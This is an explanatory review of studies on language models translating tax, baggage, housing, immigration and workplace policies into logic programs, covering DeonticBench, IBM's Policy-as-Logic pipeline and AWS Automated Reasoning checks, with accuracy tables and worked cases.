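The tax parts use the SARA cases, but without hand-encoded statutes, so a model that uses Prolog has to write the rules as well as the facts. In one case, Alice was widowed in 2016, has a son at home, earned $236,422 in 2017 and paid six farm workers $5,012 each. She legally counts as a surviving spouse, so she gets the tax brackets for joint returns. After a deduction and exemptions totaling $10,000, her income tax is about $67,040. As an employer she also owes 6% of the wages, which brings the total to $68,844. A program that starts from the wrong filing status can get the wrong amount even if every later step is correct.

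The baggage cases come from RuleArena, an earlier benchmark. The housing questions don't describe a specific situation. One asks whether municipal courts are the first to hear eviction cases in Michigan.

The immigration cases are new and come from the Administrative Appeals Office, which reviews immigration rulings. The office's published analysis reveals the outcome, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini write a narrative of the facts alone, which people then revised. Only about a fifth of the 6,483 usable decisions favored the appellant. The researchers chose 121 dismissals and 121 decisions that favored the appellant, including cases the office sent back for further work.

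### Programs that run but are wrong

Every task comes with a reference Prolog program written by OpenAI's o3. The researchers kept a program only if it ran without warnings within 20 seconds and gave the known answer. If it failed, o3 tried once more, using its earlier code and the Prolog engine's output. If the second attempt also failed, the researchers dropped the task. Human experts checked a sample of the programs for missing conditions and misstated facts, and some of the checked programs were used as examples for generating the rest.

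This filter is strict for dollar amounts but weak for yes-or-no questions, where a program that answered at random would pass within two tries 75% of the time.

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited the 618 tax and immigration programs and found faults in 20, although all 618 give answers that the benchmark accepts. They used a model for the first screening and may have missed errors, so 20 is a minimum. One of the faulty programs tests the claim that Alice and her spouse owe $7,208 on a taxable income of $42,876. Simplified, and with taxes rounded to whole dollars, it is:

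```
tax(I, 5535 + 28% of (I - 36900))       if I <= 89150
tax(I, 20165 + 31% of (I - 89150))      if I <= 140000
tax(I, 35928.50 + 36% of (I - 140000))  if I <= 250000

claim  if tax(42876, 7208)
```

Each rule includes its bracket's upper limit but not the lower one. Since $42,876 is below all three upper limits, the program derives three different taxes for the same couple: $7,208, $5,820 and $964. The program needs only the first to confirm the claim, so it runs without error and correctly outputs yes. It would also confirm that the couple owe $964. The reference program for Alice the widow leaves out the lower limits too, but it stops at the first bracket that fits, so the omission doesn't affect the result.

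In another program, two errors cancel out. Alice supports her father, Bob, and the statute allows $2,000 for the taxpayer and $2,000 for each dependent. The program omits Alice but counts Bob twice because it proves in two ways that he is a dependent, so the total is still the correct $4,000. Correcting only the double counting would make the tax $620 too high. The filter for the reference programs missed both faulty programs because it mainly tested answers.

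Immigration programs have a different weakness. In the example that Dou and colleagues print, someone posted a bond guaranteeing that an immigrant would appear when summoned. The immigrant did not appear, and the person who posted the bond argued that a defective hearing notice excused this. One of the program's rules concludes that the defect is no defense whenever the notice lacked a time or place and the person raised the argument. So the program assumes the point in dispute. A lawyer can see that step and challenge it, but running the program adds no support for it.

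### How the researchers chose the hard cases

To find hard cases, Dou and colleagues had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write Prolog twice for every task. A task became a candidate if at least one of the six attempts failed. People then removed noisy or ambiguous tasks, and the researchers put some of the rest in the hard subsets and returned the others to the training data.

This procedure biases the comparison against Prolog. It kept a task out of the hard subsets if all three models solved it in Prolog every time, even if they got it wrong when answering directly, but it did not filter tasks by whether the models could answer them directly. A win for Prolog on these subsets is therefore stronger evidence than a loss. The results for o3 on the tax-amount tasks may reflect this bias. When Jurayj and colleagues tested it on all 100 tasks, its accuracy was 19 percentage points higher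 with Prolog than with direct answers, compared with 11 points on the 35 hard ones. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

### Direct answers and Prolog compared

For tax amounts and baggage, the score is the percentage of answers within $1 of the reference. For the other parts, it is macro-F1, which averages how well a model identifies the "yes" cases and how well it identifies the "no" cases. A coin flip would score about 50 if both answers were equally common. The researchers counted a program that failed to run as the wrong answer, so a model whose programs often fail can score well below 50.

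Each cell below gives the scores for direct answers, Prolog, and Prolog with one or two worked examples in the prompt, in that order. The eight models date from April to December 2025 and are well behind current ones.

| Model | Tax amounts | Tax claims | Baggage | Housing | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19 / 7 / 24 | 30 / 41 / 39 | 7 / 2 / 42 | 20 / 45 / 47 | 51 / 56 / 53 |
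| o3 | 34 / 44 / 15 | 60 / 32 / 30 | 38 / 19 / 91 | 21 / 40 / 43 | 53 / 49 / 49 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16 / 44 / 33 | 54 / 20 / 29 | 28 / 40 / 52 | 18 / 41 / 47 | 72 / 66 / 61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 / 28 / 17 | 26 / 16 / 24 | 30 / 3 / 78 | 17 / 33 / 41 | 58 / 52 / 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 / 22 / 22 | 70 / 44 / 29 | 6 / 6 / 86 | 32 / 45 / 43 | 7 / 63 / 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 / 1 / 3 | 61 / 17 / 45 | 18 / 1 / 28 | 30 / 46 / 43 | 46 / 33 / 32 |
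| Kimi K2 | 8 / 10 / 9 | 68 / 53 / 49 | 1 / 0 / 43 | 25 / 40 / 37 | 52 / 43 / 38 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 / 9 / 1 | 67 / 27 / 38 | 13 / 5 / 23 | 26 / 44 / 39 | 53 / 36 / 24 |

Prolog with examples brought the largest gains on the baggage questions, where all eight models improved and o3's score rose from 37.8 (95% confidence interval 26 to 49) to 90.8 (84 to 96). GPT-5.2-Codex, a model built for programming, reached 95.5. Without the examples, seven of the eight models did worse in Prolog than when they answered directly, so the examples contributed a great deal to the gains. No setting gave examples to a model that answered directly.

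The examples may even have supplied a rule that the airline's policy leaves out. In one case, Linda flies business class on a $186 ticket with four checked bags. Two travel free, the third costs $150 and the fourth $200. A free bag can weigh up to 70 pounds without a surcharge, but a paid bag only 50, so Linda's 54-pound bag costs $70 less if it is one of the free ones. The reference program tries every choice of two free bags and reports the lowest total, $1,166. If the first two bags listed travel free, the total is $1,236. Xiao and Cai point out that the rules don't specify which bags count as free. A worked example may show a model which convention the benchmark expects, and without one the model has to guess.

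Prolog also raised every model's score on housing, with or without examples. GPT-5.1 went from 18.4 (11 to 27) to 46.8 (36 to 58). These gains don't establish that models apply housing law better in Prolog, even though the selection of hard cases worked against Prolog. No model reached 50, and the direct answers scored far below a coin flip, which suggests that the models often gave the same wrong answer. If so, anything that makes the answers less predictable will raise the score, including mistakes in the programs.

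Some of the low scores may also reflect debatable reference answers. The reference answer to the Michigan question is yes, but under one of the provisions supplied with it, a case starts in a municipal court only where no district court operates, so a careful reader could reasonably answer no.

On tax claims, seven of the eight models scored lower with Prolog. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70.0 (53 to 86) to 28.7 (14 to 46) with examples. The hard subset was selected using the Prolog failures of Claude and other models, so the selection caused some of this drop. Models not used in the selection, such as Gemini and Qwen3, also did much worse with Prolog, though they may struggle with the same cases. A comparison on all 276 claims would be much more informative.

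Prolog had mixed results on tax amounts. Without examples, it raised o3's score from 33.5 (20 to 49) to 44.4 (29 to 60) and GPT-5.1's from 15.9 (6 to 29) to 44.0 (29 to 60), but it cut Claude's by about half and Gemini's to almost zero. Adding examples, which had helped with baggage, lowered o3's score to 15.2. More reasoning effort didn't consistently raise scores either.

On immigration appeals, six models did better with direct answers and two with Prolog. The intervals are so wide that only GPT-5.1's direct score of 71.5 (55 to 88) is clearly above guessing in the table. Claude scored 7.2 with direct answers and 63 with Prolog, but the difference probably doesn't reflect better legal reasoning. Misreading the law is unlikely to produce a score as low as 7.2 on 28 evenly divided cases, so the scoring program may have been unable to read many of Claude's direct answers.

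### Why the programs failed

As in the earlier tax experiments, models abstained more often and gave fewer wrong answers with Prolog than without it. But in many of the Prolog failures, the program ran and printed a wrong answer. Dou and colleagues compared failed programs with the reference programs and sorted the errors into four types. A model could apply the wrong rule, choose the right rule but misstate a fact such as a person's filing status, get the rule and facts right but the calculation wrong, or make an ordinary programming mistake. The figures are percentages of errors, and some rows don't add up to 100.

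| Part | Examples in prompt | Wrong rule | Wrong fact | Wrong calculation | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | No | 35 | 52 | 13 | 0 |
| Tax amounts | Yes | 31 | 42 | 22 | 6 |
| Tax claims | No | 47 | 42 | 12 | 0 |
| Tax claims | Yes | 55 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Baggage | No | 12 | 6 | 75 | 7 |
| Baggage | Yes | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Housing | No | 93.5 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Housing | Yes | 96.8 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
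| Immigration | No | 77.3 | 0 | 0 | 22.7 |
| Immigration | Yes | 42.6 | 11.5 | 0 | 42.3 |

Arithmetic mistakes dominate the baggage errors. Prolog does the arithmetic itself, so these are mistakes in how the model set up the calculation. They include mistakes in optimizing over the bags, some of which may be due to the unstated convention about free bags.

The table covers only cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 all failed on every attempt. It leaves out errors that a model makes on only some attempts, which a second attempt might expose. For baggage with examples, the 100% figure covers at most about seven cases, because o3 alone solved roughly 91% of the 80. Any faults in the reference programs also affect the classification.

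Of the four types of error, Prolog itself could be expected to detect only programming bugs, and outside immigration these make up at most 7% of the total.

### Short texts that are still hard

Length does not appear to be the main problem, because the tax questions would then be the hardest and the immigration appeals the easiest. Hard appeals average 369 tokens of law and 408 tokens of facts, about a page in total, yet most models did no better than guessing on them. The hard housing questions have about a quarter as much rule text as housing questions in general. In tax, every case comes with the same statutes, so their length can't explain why a model solves one case and fails another.

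Some tax cases may be harder partly because they need more rules. Reference programs for the hard tax amounts average 1,236 tokens, compared with 945 for all tax amounts. But in housing, the hard cases have shorter programs, at 680 tokens compared with 1,350.

Immigration appeals are probably hard because they call for judgment. In the bond case, the law requires officials to consider how extensive the violation was, whether it was intentional, whether the person acted in good faith, and what steps the person took to comply, but it assigns no weights to these factors. Neither shortening the text nor using a solver would supply them. This doesn't show that length is harmless, since the parts of the benchmark differ in much more than length.

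### Training a model to write Prolog

Models have seen far less Prolog than English, so training might improve their programs. Dou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, in three stages. It first learned to imitate the reference programs (supervised fine-tuning), then to prefer them to programs written by the untrained model. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it wrote its own programs and received a reward of 1 when the output matched the known answer. A program that ran but gave a wrong answer earned nothing, while one that failed to run could earn up to 0.2 for using the same predicates as the reference.

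With examples in the prompt, the full training raised the baggage score from 15.9 to 60.4 and the tax-claims score from 29.1 to 54.0. On hard tax amounts, however, the model's best score at any stage and in any setting was 9.9%, from direct answers after the first stage. Without examples, the model solved almost no baggage cases even after training.

Two features of the setup may have limited the model's performance on tax amounts. At most 65 of the 100 cases were available for training, because the other 35 were in the test. The reinforcement learning stage also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which is shorter than the average reference program for a hard tax amount. A larger model with more training cases and a higher token limit might do better. But the reward would still miss some errors, since the program that derives three different taxes for one couple would receive the full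 reward.

### Later results

In June 2026 Dou and colleagues reused the same hard subsets for *DAR*, the experiments in which models search the statutes with file tools. They also ran GPT-5.1 without tools and with its reasoning mode off. Its direct answers scored 54.3 on tax amounts and 86.3 on baggage, compared with 15.9 and 28.4 in April. Both new scores are higher than the model's best Prolog scores from April. GPT-5.2's direct score on baggage fell from 29.9 to 2.5. Because the direct scores changed so much, the April figures are weak evidence of how much Prolog helps or hurts either model.

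Newer open models did better on tax claims. The largest Qwen3.5 model scored 78.2 when it answered directly and 90.6 when it used tools to search the statute, without formalizing anything. On baggage questions, its score fell from 19.2 when it answered directly to zero when it used the same tools.

By November, small models could answer most ordinary SARA tax questions directly. Xiao and Cai gave Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B 96 of the 100 tax-amount questions as they appear in LegalBench, a collection of legal tests for language models. The models came within about 10% of the reference amount on 87 to 91 of them. LegalBench's scoring program had accepted only 8 or 9 of the same answers from each model because it deleted decimal points, which turned $259,487.13 into nearly $26 million. A 10% margin is much looser than DeonticBench's $1, and these were mostly not the hard cases.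 Neither follow-up had models write Prolog programs, so they don't show whether writing Prolog on the spot would still help a current model with any of these rules.

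## Policy-as-Logic: baggage fees, tax, basketball trades and workplace conduct

A model that writes a new program for every question can misread the rules differently each time. The alternative is to translate a policy into a program once and reuse it. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) tested this with a system they built at IBM. A strong model wrote the program for each policy, so weaker models only had to pick out the facts of each question. This raised one model's accuracy on baggage fees from 38% to 100%, but made almost no difference to judgments about workplace conduct.

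### The four tasks

Three of the tasks come from *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), which also supplied DeonticBench's baggage cases. *RuleArena* contains 816 problems that depend on 95 real rules. In the 300 baggage problems, a model must calculate the cost of a trip on American Airlines, including the ticket. In the 300 tax problems, it must complete US tax forms and give the amount owed or refunded. In the 216 basketball problems, it must decide whether proposed contracts and trades obey the rules of the NBA, the main North American league. If any don't, it must name the forbidden transaction and the team responsible.

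Each set has three difficulty levels, with more bags, tax forms, or teams and players at the higher levels. Scripts compute the reference answers for baggage and tax. People familiar with the league's rules wrote and labeled the basketball problems.

The models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2024 often added a bag's oversize and overweight fees, although the airline charges only the higher of the two. They also confused similar exceptions to the basketball salary limit and made arithmetic errors. They overlooked rules that apply only under certain conditions more often than rules that apply to every case. Adding irrelevant tax forms filled with zeros lowered accuracy considerably, while meaningless filler made little difference. Writing a Python program for each baggage question raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32% to 44% at the easiest level and from 16% to 33% at the middle one.

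The fourth task uses 300 examples from the training data of PolyGuard, a content-moderation tool. A model must classify each one as safe or unsafe under a workplace conduct policy.

### Translating once, extracting every time

Nair and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each policy into an answer set program. Answer set programming is a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for whole sets of conclusions that fit the rules. An answer set contains exactly the conclusions that follow from the facts and rules if everything outside the set counts as false. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) gives two small examples, which look like this in the notation used for zelmorin:

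```
Program 1:   p(a)
             q(X)  if p(X) and not r(X)

Program 2:   a  if not b
             b  if not a
```

The first program has one answer set, which contains `p(a)` and `q(a)`, because nothing proves `r(a)`. The second has two, one containing only `a` and the other only `b`. A Prolog engine would loop on the second program, because proving `a` requires testing `b`, which requires testing `a` again. Clingo, the solver that Nair and colleagues used, can find both sets and rank them by a stated criterion such as cost. This makes it useful for policies that leave a choice open.

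Opus was prompted to encode every rule, exception and edge case, and to leave out facts about any particular person. The same step produced a schema, a list of the facts the program needs. For each question, a weaker model received the question and the schema, but not the policy, and filled in the list. Ordinary code turned the list into logical facts, Clingo solved the program, and ordinary code turned the result into a dollar amount or a decision.

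As with the hand-encoded tax rules, a reader can check the program once and after that check only the facts listed for each question. In one baggage question, about a passenger flying from Wuhan to Portland, IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B listed the route as "U.S." instead of "China", so the solver applied domestic fees and returned $2,249 instead of $2,314. An airline clerk could spot that error in the list without reading the program.

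Like the zelmorin program, this one still gives an answer when facts are missing. If the model left out a passenger's fifth bag, Clingo would calculate the fee for four. Nair and colleagues suggest asking the user for missing information, but their experiments don't test this.

### Linda's four bags

For Linda, the business-class passenger from DeonticBench, the extracting model would list her cabin, her domestic route, her $186 ticket, and the dimensions and weight of each bag. The program supplies everything else, including the weight limits from American Airlines' *Checked bag policy*, which are 70 pounds for a free bag and 50 for a paid one. In the case's reference program, the surcharge for a bag over its weight limit is $30 up to 53 pounds, $100 up to 70 and $200 up to 100. If a bag's length, width and height add up to more than 62 inches, the surcharge is $30 up to 65 inches and $200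 above that. When a bag is both overweight and oversized, only the higher surcharge applies.

| Bag | Total dimensions | Weight | Surcharge if free | Surcharge if paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77 in | 95 lb | $200 | $200 |
| B | 80 in | 74 lb | $200 | $200 |
| C | 63 in | 54 lb | $30 | $100 |
| D | 88 in | 52 lb | $200 | $200 |

A "free" bag can still incur a surcharge, because only its basic fee is waived. The basic fees for Linda's two paid bags come to $350. A much simplified answer set program for her case would be:

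```
choose exactly two bags B with free(B)

weight_limit(B, 70)  if free(B)
weight_limit(B, 50)  if bag(B) and not free(B)
surcharge(B, S)      if S is the higher of B's two surcharges

total = ticket + basic fees + surcharges
minimize total
```

There are six ways to choose the two free bags. The three that include bag C incur $630 in surcharges, for a total of $186 + $350 + $630 = $1,166. The other three cost $70 more. The last line of the program makes Clingo return the lower total.

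Nair and colleagues added the minimum-cost instruction because the airline's policy doesn't specify which bags are free. RuleArena's script gives free status to the bags that save the most money, so the instruction makes the program follow the same rule as the reference answers. Xiao and Cai consider such an instruction a change to the task because it specifies something the original question left open. The models that answered directly used RuleArena's prompts, which don't include the instruction.

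### Accuracy

Nair and colleagues compared the pipeline with direct prompting on four open models, all much weaker than the best current models. Each cell lists percent accuracy for direct prompting, direct prompting with a worked example, and the pipeline. They did not test direct prompting with a worked example on the workplace task.

| Model | Baggage | Tax | Basketball | Workplace conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
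| GPT-OSS-120B | 38 / 37 / 100 | 7 / 10 / 31 | 25 / 12 / 48 | 95 / – / 96 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 / 7 / 94 | 2 / 7 / 31 | 39 / 33 / 50 | 96 / – / 94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 / 7 / 97 | 0 / 3 / 31 | 27 / 32 / 49 | 96 / – / 97 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1 / 1 / 61 | 0 / 0 / 31 | 32 / 29 / 36 | 96 / – / 93 |

Granite could answer hardly any of the baggage questions directly, but it got 61% right when it only had to extract the facts. With GPT-OSS-120B, the pipeline made no errors at any level of difficulty, so the program matched RuleArena's script on all 300 cases.

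Basketball improved less, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of extracting facts about several transactions at once. In one case, a player had earned $16 million a year and was about to sign for $30 million. Granite recorded $30 million as his old salary, and the system missed a violation. The program may also omit or misstate some of the league's rules, since the three larger models all scored 41% on the hardest problems.

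### Six kinds of rewording

The answer to a policy question should not depend on the tone in which someone asks it. To test this, a language model rewrote every question in six ways: making it longer, paraphrasing it, adding distracting text, adding misleading context, making it cheerful, and making it frustrated. Another model checked that the meaning had not changed. The accuracy figures in the table are for GPT-OSS-120B without a worked example, and the token counts are averages per question.

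| Task | Direct: original / reworded | Pipeline: original / reworded | Tokens, direct | Tokens, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage | 38 / 27 | 100 / 98 | 11,684 | 1,175 |
| Tax | 7 / 0 | 31 / 29 | 9,816 | 4,143 |
| Basketball | 25 / 22 | 48 / 46 | 21,846 | 2,879 |
| Workplace conduct | 95 / 94 | 96 / 93 | 502 | 975 |

Rewording can change the pipeline's answer only if it changes the facts the model extracts, because Clingo returns the same answer for the same facts, whether that answer is right or wrong. On baggage, this made the pipeline clearly more robust than direct prompting. On basketball, the two methods lost about the same amount, and on workplace conduct the pipeline lost slightly more.

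The tax result is harder to interpret. With direct prompting, none of the four models answered any reworded question correctly, with or without an example. This is surprising over six versions of 300 questions, because GPT-OSS had answered 10% of the original questions correctly with an example. The reworded questions still contained the necessary facts, since the pipeline scored almost as well as before. Perhaps the rewording changed the layout of the forms or the format of the answers in a way that affected only direct prompting.

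The pipeline used about a tenth as many tokens per baggage question because the model no longer had to read the policy. The saving was smaller on tax. On workplace conduct, the pipeline used nearly twice as many tokens because the schema was longer than the policy. The counts leave out the one-time translation of the policy, which matters little if thousands of people ask about the same policy. The pipeline wrote longer outputs, at 280 tokens per baggage question compared with 63. Providers usually charge more for output than for input, so the saving in money would be smaller than the saving in tokens.

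### Why workplace conduct gained nothing

Nair and colleagues distinguish objective criteria, which depend on knowledge, from subjective ones, which depend on belief. Whether a bag weighs more than 50 pounds is objective, since a scale can settle it. Deciding whether a message shows someone breaking a rule about drugs at work requires judgment, so that criterion is subjective.

One rule in the workplace policy forbids working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. For this rule, the schema has a yes-or-no entry for whether the text contains substance abuse on duty, and the model's answer determines the solver's result almost entirely. In one example, a personnel department sent a reminder that using vape pens before meetings violates company policy. Granite wrongly treated the reminder as a case of substance abuse, so the pipeline labeled it unsafe even though the program itself made no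 error.

The test also could not have shown much benefit, because direct prompting was already right at least 95% of the time. A solver might be more useful for a conduct policy with many exceptions. It could work out, for example, whether a manager's permission overrides a ban on alcohol at a company event. But a model or a person would still have to judge whether an ambiguous email counted as permission.

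### Who wrote the program and who answered

In the main comparison, a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, read the policies and wrote the pipeline's programs, while the direct answers came entirely from the four weaker models. Testing whether the logic itself helps would require direct answers from Opus or programs written by the weaker models. The results do support the practical claim that a company could pay for one good translation of its policies into programs and then use a cheap model for each customer.

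The direct answers may also have been weaker than necessary. RuleArena prompts models to work step by step, but the answers averaged only 63 tokens on baggage and 28 on tax, and 28 tokens are too few to show the calculations for several tax forms. The counts may exclude reasoning done before the reply, but if they don't, the models barely worked through the rules.

The unstated rule about free bags also put direct prompting at a disadvantage. Clingo returned more than one answer set for 94 of the 300 baggage questions. If those are the questions where the choice of free bags affects the price, the ambiguity could have lowered GPT-OSS's score by at most 31 points. Adding those points would raise its score from 38% to 69%, still far below the pipeline's.

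Nair and colleagues didn't run the method of writing a separate program for each question, but took its scores from other papers. They cite 40% as the best result on baggage from Dou and colleagues, but that was GPT-5.1's score on the 80 hard cases with no worked example. With examples, o3 and GPT-5.2-Codex exceeded 90% on the same cases. The other figures Nair and colleagues cite, 18% to 44%, are from the 2024 models that wrote Python for RuleArena. So the study doesn't establish that translating a policy once is more accurate than writing a program for each question, although it is cheaper and leaves far less code to check.

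### The same tax score four times

With the pipeline, all four models scored 31% on tax, and their scores were also identical at each difficulty level: 58% on the easiest problems, 28% on the middle ones and 7% on the hardest. This would be unlikely if extraction caused most of the errors, because the models differ so much in ability. On baggage, Granite trailed the others by more than 30 points.

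The most likely explanation is a defect in something the models shared, such as the translated program, though this is an inference. Accuracy fell as the problems added more tax forms, as one would expect if the program omitted or misstated rules for those forms. Nair and colleagues also acknowledge that automatic translation doesn't guarantee full coverage and that some of their programs have known gaps. A rounding error could also be the cause, because they accepted only exact matches.

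Granite made extraction errors on tax. In one of the hardest problems, it copied business receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, which changed the final result by $1,956. Yet it solved as many of the hardest problems as GPT-OSS. If the program was already wrong for most of these cases, correct extraction would have made no difference.

Faults in RuleArena explain only a small part of the low score. A taxpayer whose credits exceed the tax should enter zero on one line of the tax form, but the script that produces the reference answers carries the negative number forward. In one case, this turns a debt of $703 into a refund of $387. When Xiao and Cai corrected the script, 27 of the 300 answers changed. Those changes could move a system's score by at most nine percentage points, but the pipeline failed on 69% of the problems.

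Newer models do much better on these problems without a solver. Xiao and Cai gave all 300 problems to three small models with reasoning set to high levels. Against the original answers, Gemma 4 31B scored 65%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70% and GPT-6 Luna scored 80%. With the corrected answers, their scores rose to between 73% and 87%.

If the program is at fault, using one of these models for extraction would probably not help the pipeline much, because a wrong rule affects every taxpayer it covers. But correcting the rule once would fix it for all of them. Han and colleagues made such corrections by comparing their tax programs with sample returns and repairing the mismatches. The pipeline Nair and colleagues describe has no such step.

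## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: testing a chatbot's answer against a policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a system that lets people test and correct a translated policy before anyone relies on it. The system tests answers that a chatbot has already written, much as the system Bench-Capon and colleagues described would have tested a benefit clerk's assessment. Nair and colleagues' pipeline, by contrast, produces the answers itself.

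AWS released Automated Reasoning checks in August 2025. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), nearly all of whom work for AWS, explain how the system works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* and report more than 99% "soundness". The figure is correct as they define it, but a system can score well by approving very few answers, and this one approved very few.

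### From a document to rules that people can vet

The first part of the system translates a policy document into SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. SMT-LIB puts each operator before the things it applies to, so `(=> x y)` means "if x, then y". If a park charges 75% of its usual fee in the low season, the rule is:

```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
```

Each variable, such as `isLowSeason`, has a type and a description in plain English. Models later use the descriptions to match a customer's words to the variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the product's documentation, gives the example of a variable for length of service. If the description doesn't mention that the unit is months, a model may not convert "2 years" to 24.

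The system splits a long document into passages, and a model writes variables and rules for each. If the code is malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again. The system then combines the results, merging variables that seem to mean the same thing. If a rule and its exception come from different passages and still use separate variables for the same refund, the exception can't affect the rule.

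Reviewers can then vet the rules. An automatic check lists unused variables and contradictory rules. Reviewers can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in English generated from fixed templates, so no model can introduce errors into the English version. They can also write test questions with known answers, or have the solver generate situations that the rules allow and then judge for themselves whether each should be possible.

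AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* illustrates the last method with a policy that gives parental leave to full-time employees after 12 months. The solver might generate a case in which an employee is eligible after three months. This can happen if the rule grants leave to people with a year's service but doesn't deny it to anyone else. The English sentence implies the denial, but a translator can easily leave it out. A reviewer can reject the case and explain why, and the system then proposes a change to the rules.

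### Translating and testing an answer

The second part of the system checks each answer. Several models, three in the main tests, independently translate the question and answer into premises and conclusions, using the policy's variables. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" has the premise that the visitor's funds are at least $50 and the conclusion that entry is allowed. An answer with several claims can produce several such pairs.

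The solver Z3 then compares the translations by meaning, so they don't have to be identical. Each pair of premise and conclusion gets a confidence score, the share of translations that entail "if the premise holds, so does the conclusion". If two models translate an answer as refusing entry and one translates it as allowing it, the refusal scores 2/3 and the permission 1/3. By default, all the translations must agree. Bayless and colleagues call this redundant translation. Like the check for matching tax answers, it can't catch a mistake that every model makes.

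If the translations agree, Z3 tests the claim against the policy. It checks whether the conclusion must be true by looking for a case in which the rules and the premise hold but the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows. The table defines the main verdicts, with examples for a policy under which full-time employees with more than 12 months' service can take parental leave and nobody else can.

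| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion must be true, given the policy and the premise | "You've worked full-time for 18 months, so you can take leave." |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | "You've worked full-time for three months, so you can take leave." |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | "You've worked here for two years, so you can take leave." |
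| Impossible | The premise contradicts the policy or itself, or the rules contradict each other | The employee claims to work both full-time and part-time. |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few of the translations agree | "It depends on their situation." |

Valid, Invalid and Satisfiable correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. The system has to check for Impossible cases first. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every answer would otherwise count as both Valid and Invalid. Two other results cover text that the models can't express in the policy's variables and text that is too long or complex to process.

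When the verdict is Valid or Invalid, the system also lists the rules that determine it. For Satisfiable, it gives one case in which the answer is right and one in which the answer is wrong.

### Can a senior get into the park for $35.40?

Bayless and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented park. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off, but anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half of the resulting fee with credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs 60 cents, but visitors must buy credits in blocks of five, and using any caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

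A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Senior discount | −$15.00 | −$9.375 |
| Processing fee | +$10.00 | +$10.00 |
| Admission fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Paid with credits | – | −$15.00 |
| Cost of the credits | – | +$9.00 |
| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
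| Tax | +$3.25 | +$3.2125 |
| Total | $35.75 | $35.34 |

So the visitor can get in with six cents to spare. Using 15 credits saves $6, slightly more than the $5.63 discount the visitor loses. No other number works, because 10 credits save only $4 and 20 would cover more than half of the fee.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, judged the chatbot's "no" to be correct. Opus considered credits but dismissed them without doing the calculation, because their discount was smaller. Z3 found the case with 15 credits and returned Satisfiable, so the system didn't approve the answer.

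Satisfiable is still an odd verdict, since the visitor asked whether entry was possible and it is. By the paper's definitions, a chatbot that correctly answered "yes" would get the same verdict, because the visitor can't get in without using credits. The system uses a restricted form of SMT-LIB that can't express "there is some number of credits that works". The system treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about the visitor, so neither "yes" nor "no" follows. The chatbot would have to mention the 15 credits to get a Valid verdict.

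The result also depends on a debatable reading of the policy, and Z3 can't determine whether the park intended that reading. The calculation applies the tax to the $32.125 the visitor pays out. If the tax applied to the full admission fee of $38.125, the total after credits would be $35.94, and the chatbot's "no" would be right.

### What 99% soundness means

For the main test, Bayless and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a set of questions whose answers often hold only under stated conditions. They kept 349 valid answers and added 173 others. Most of the others were valid answers that they had altered by dropping a condition, reversing the claim or combining contradictory conditions. The system translated the source documents without any human vetting. The counts show that it judged each of the 522 answers three times, for 1,566 decisions. In the strictest setting, where all three translations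 had to agree, the results were:

| | Approved as Valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 163 | 884 |
| Other answers | 13 | 506 |

The researchers define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The system made 13 wrong approvals in 1,566 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.2%. But it approved only 176 times, so 7.4% of its approvals were wrong. It also failed to approve valid answers 84% of the time.

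The measure also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. A third of the answers in this test were flawed, so a checker that approved every answer would have scored 67%. The same checker would score 99% if the chatbot were right 99% of the time.

A revised version of the paper under the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues, defends the use of soundness. Their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval, which soundness measures. An, Bayless and colleagues argue that in finance or healthcare a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong rejection, because a rejected answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or on to a human agent. They acknowledge that soundness rewards abstention, and they also report recall, the share of valid answers approved.

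This is a reasonable argument for a company that wants to limit its total number of mistakes. But a customer service agent who sees "Valid" needs to know how often that verdict is wrong, and soundness doesn't measure this. The 7.4% figure isn't a general answer either, because it would fall with a better chatbot. If 90% of a chatbot's answers were valid and the system's error rates stayed the same, about 1.8% of the approvals would be wrong.

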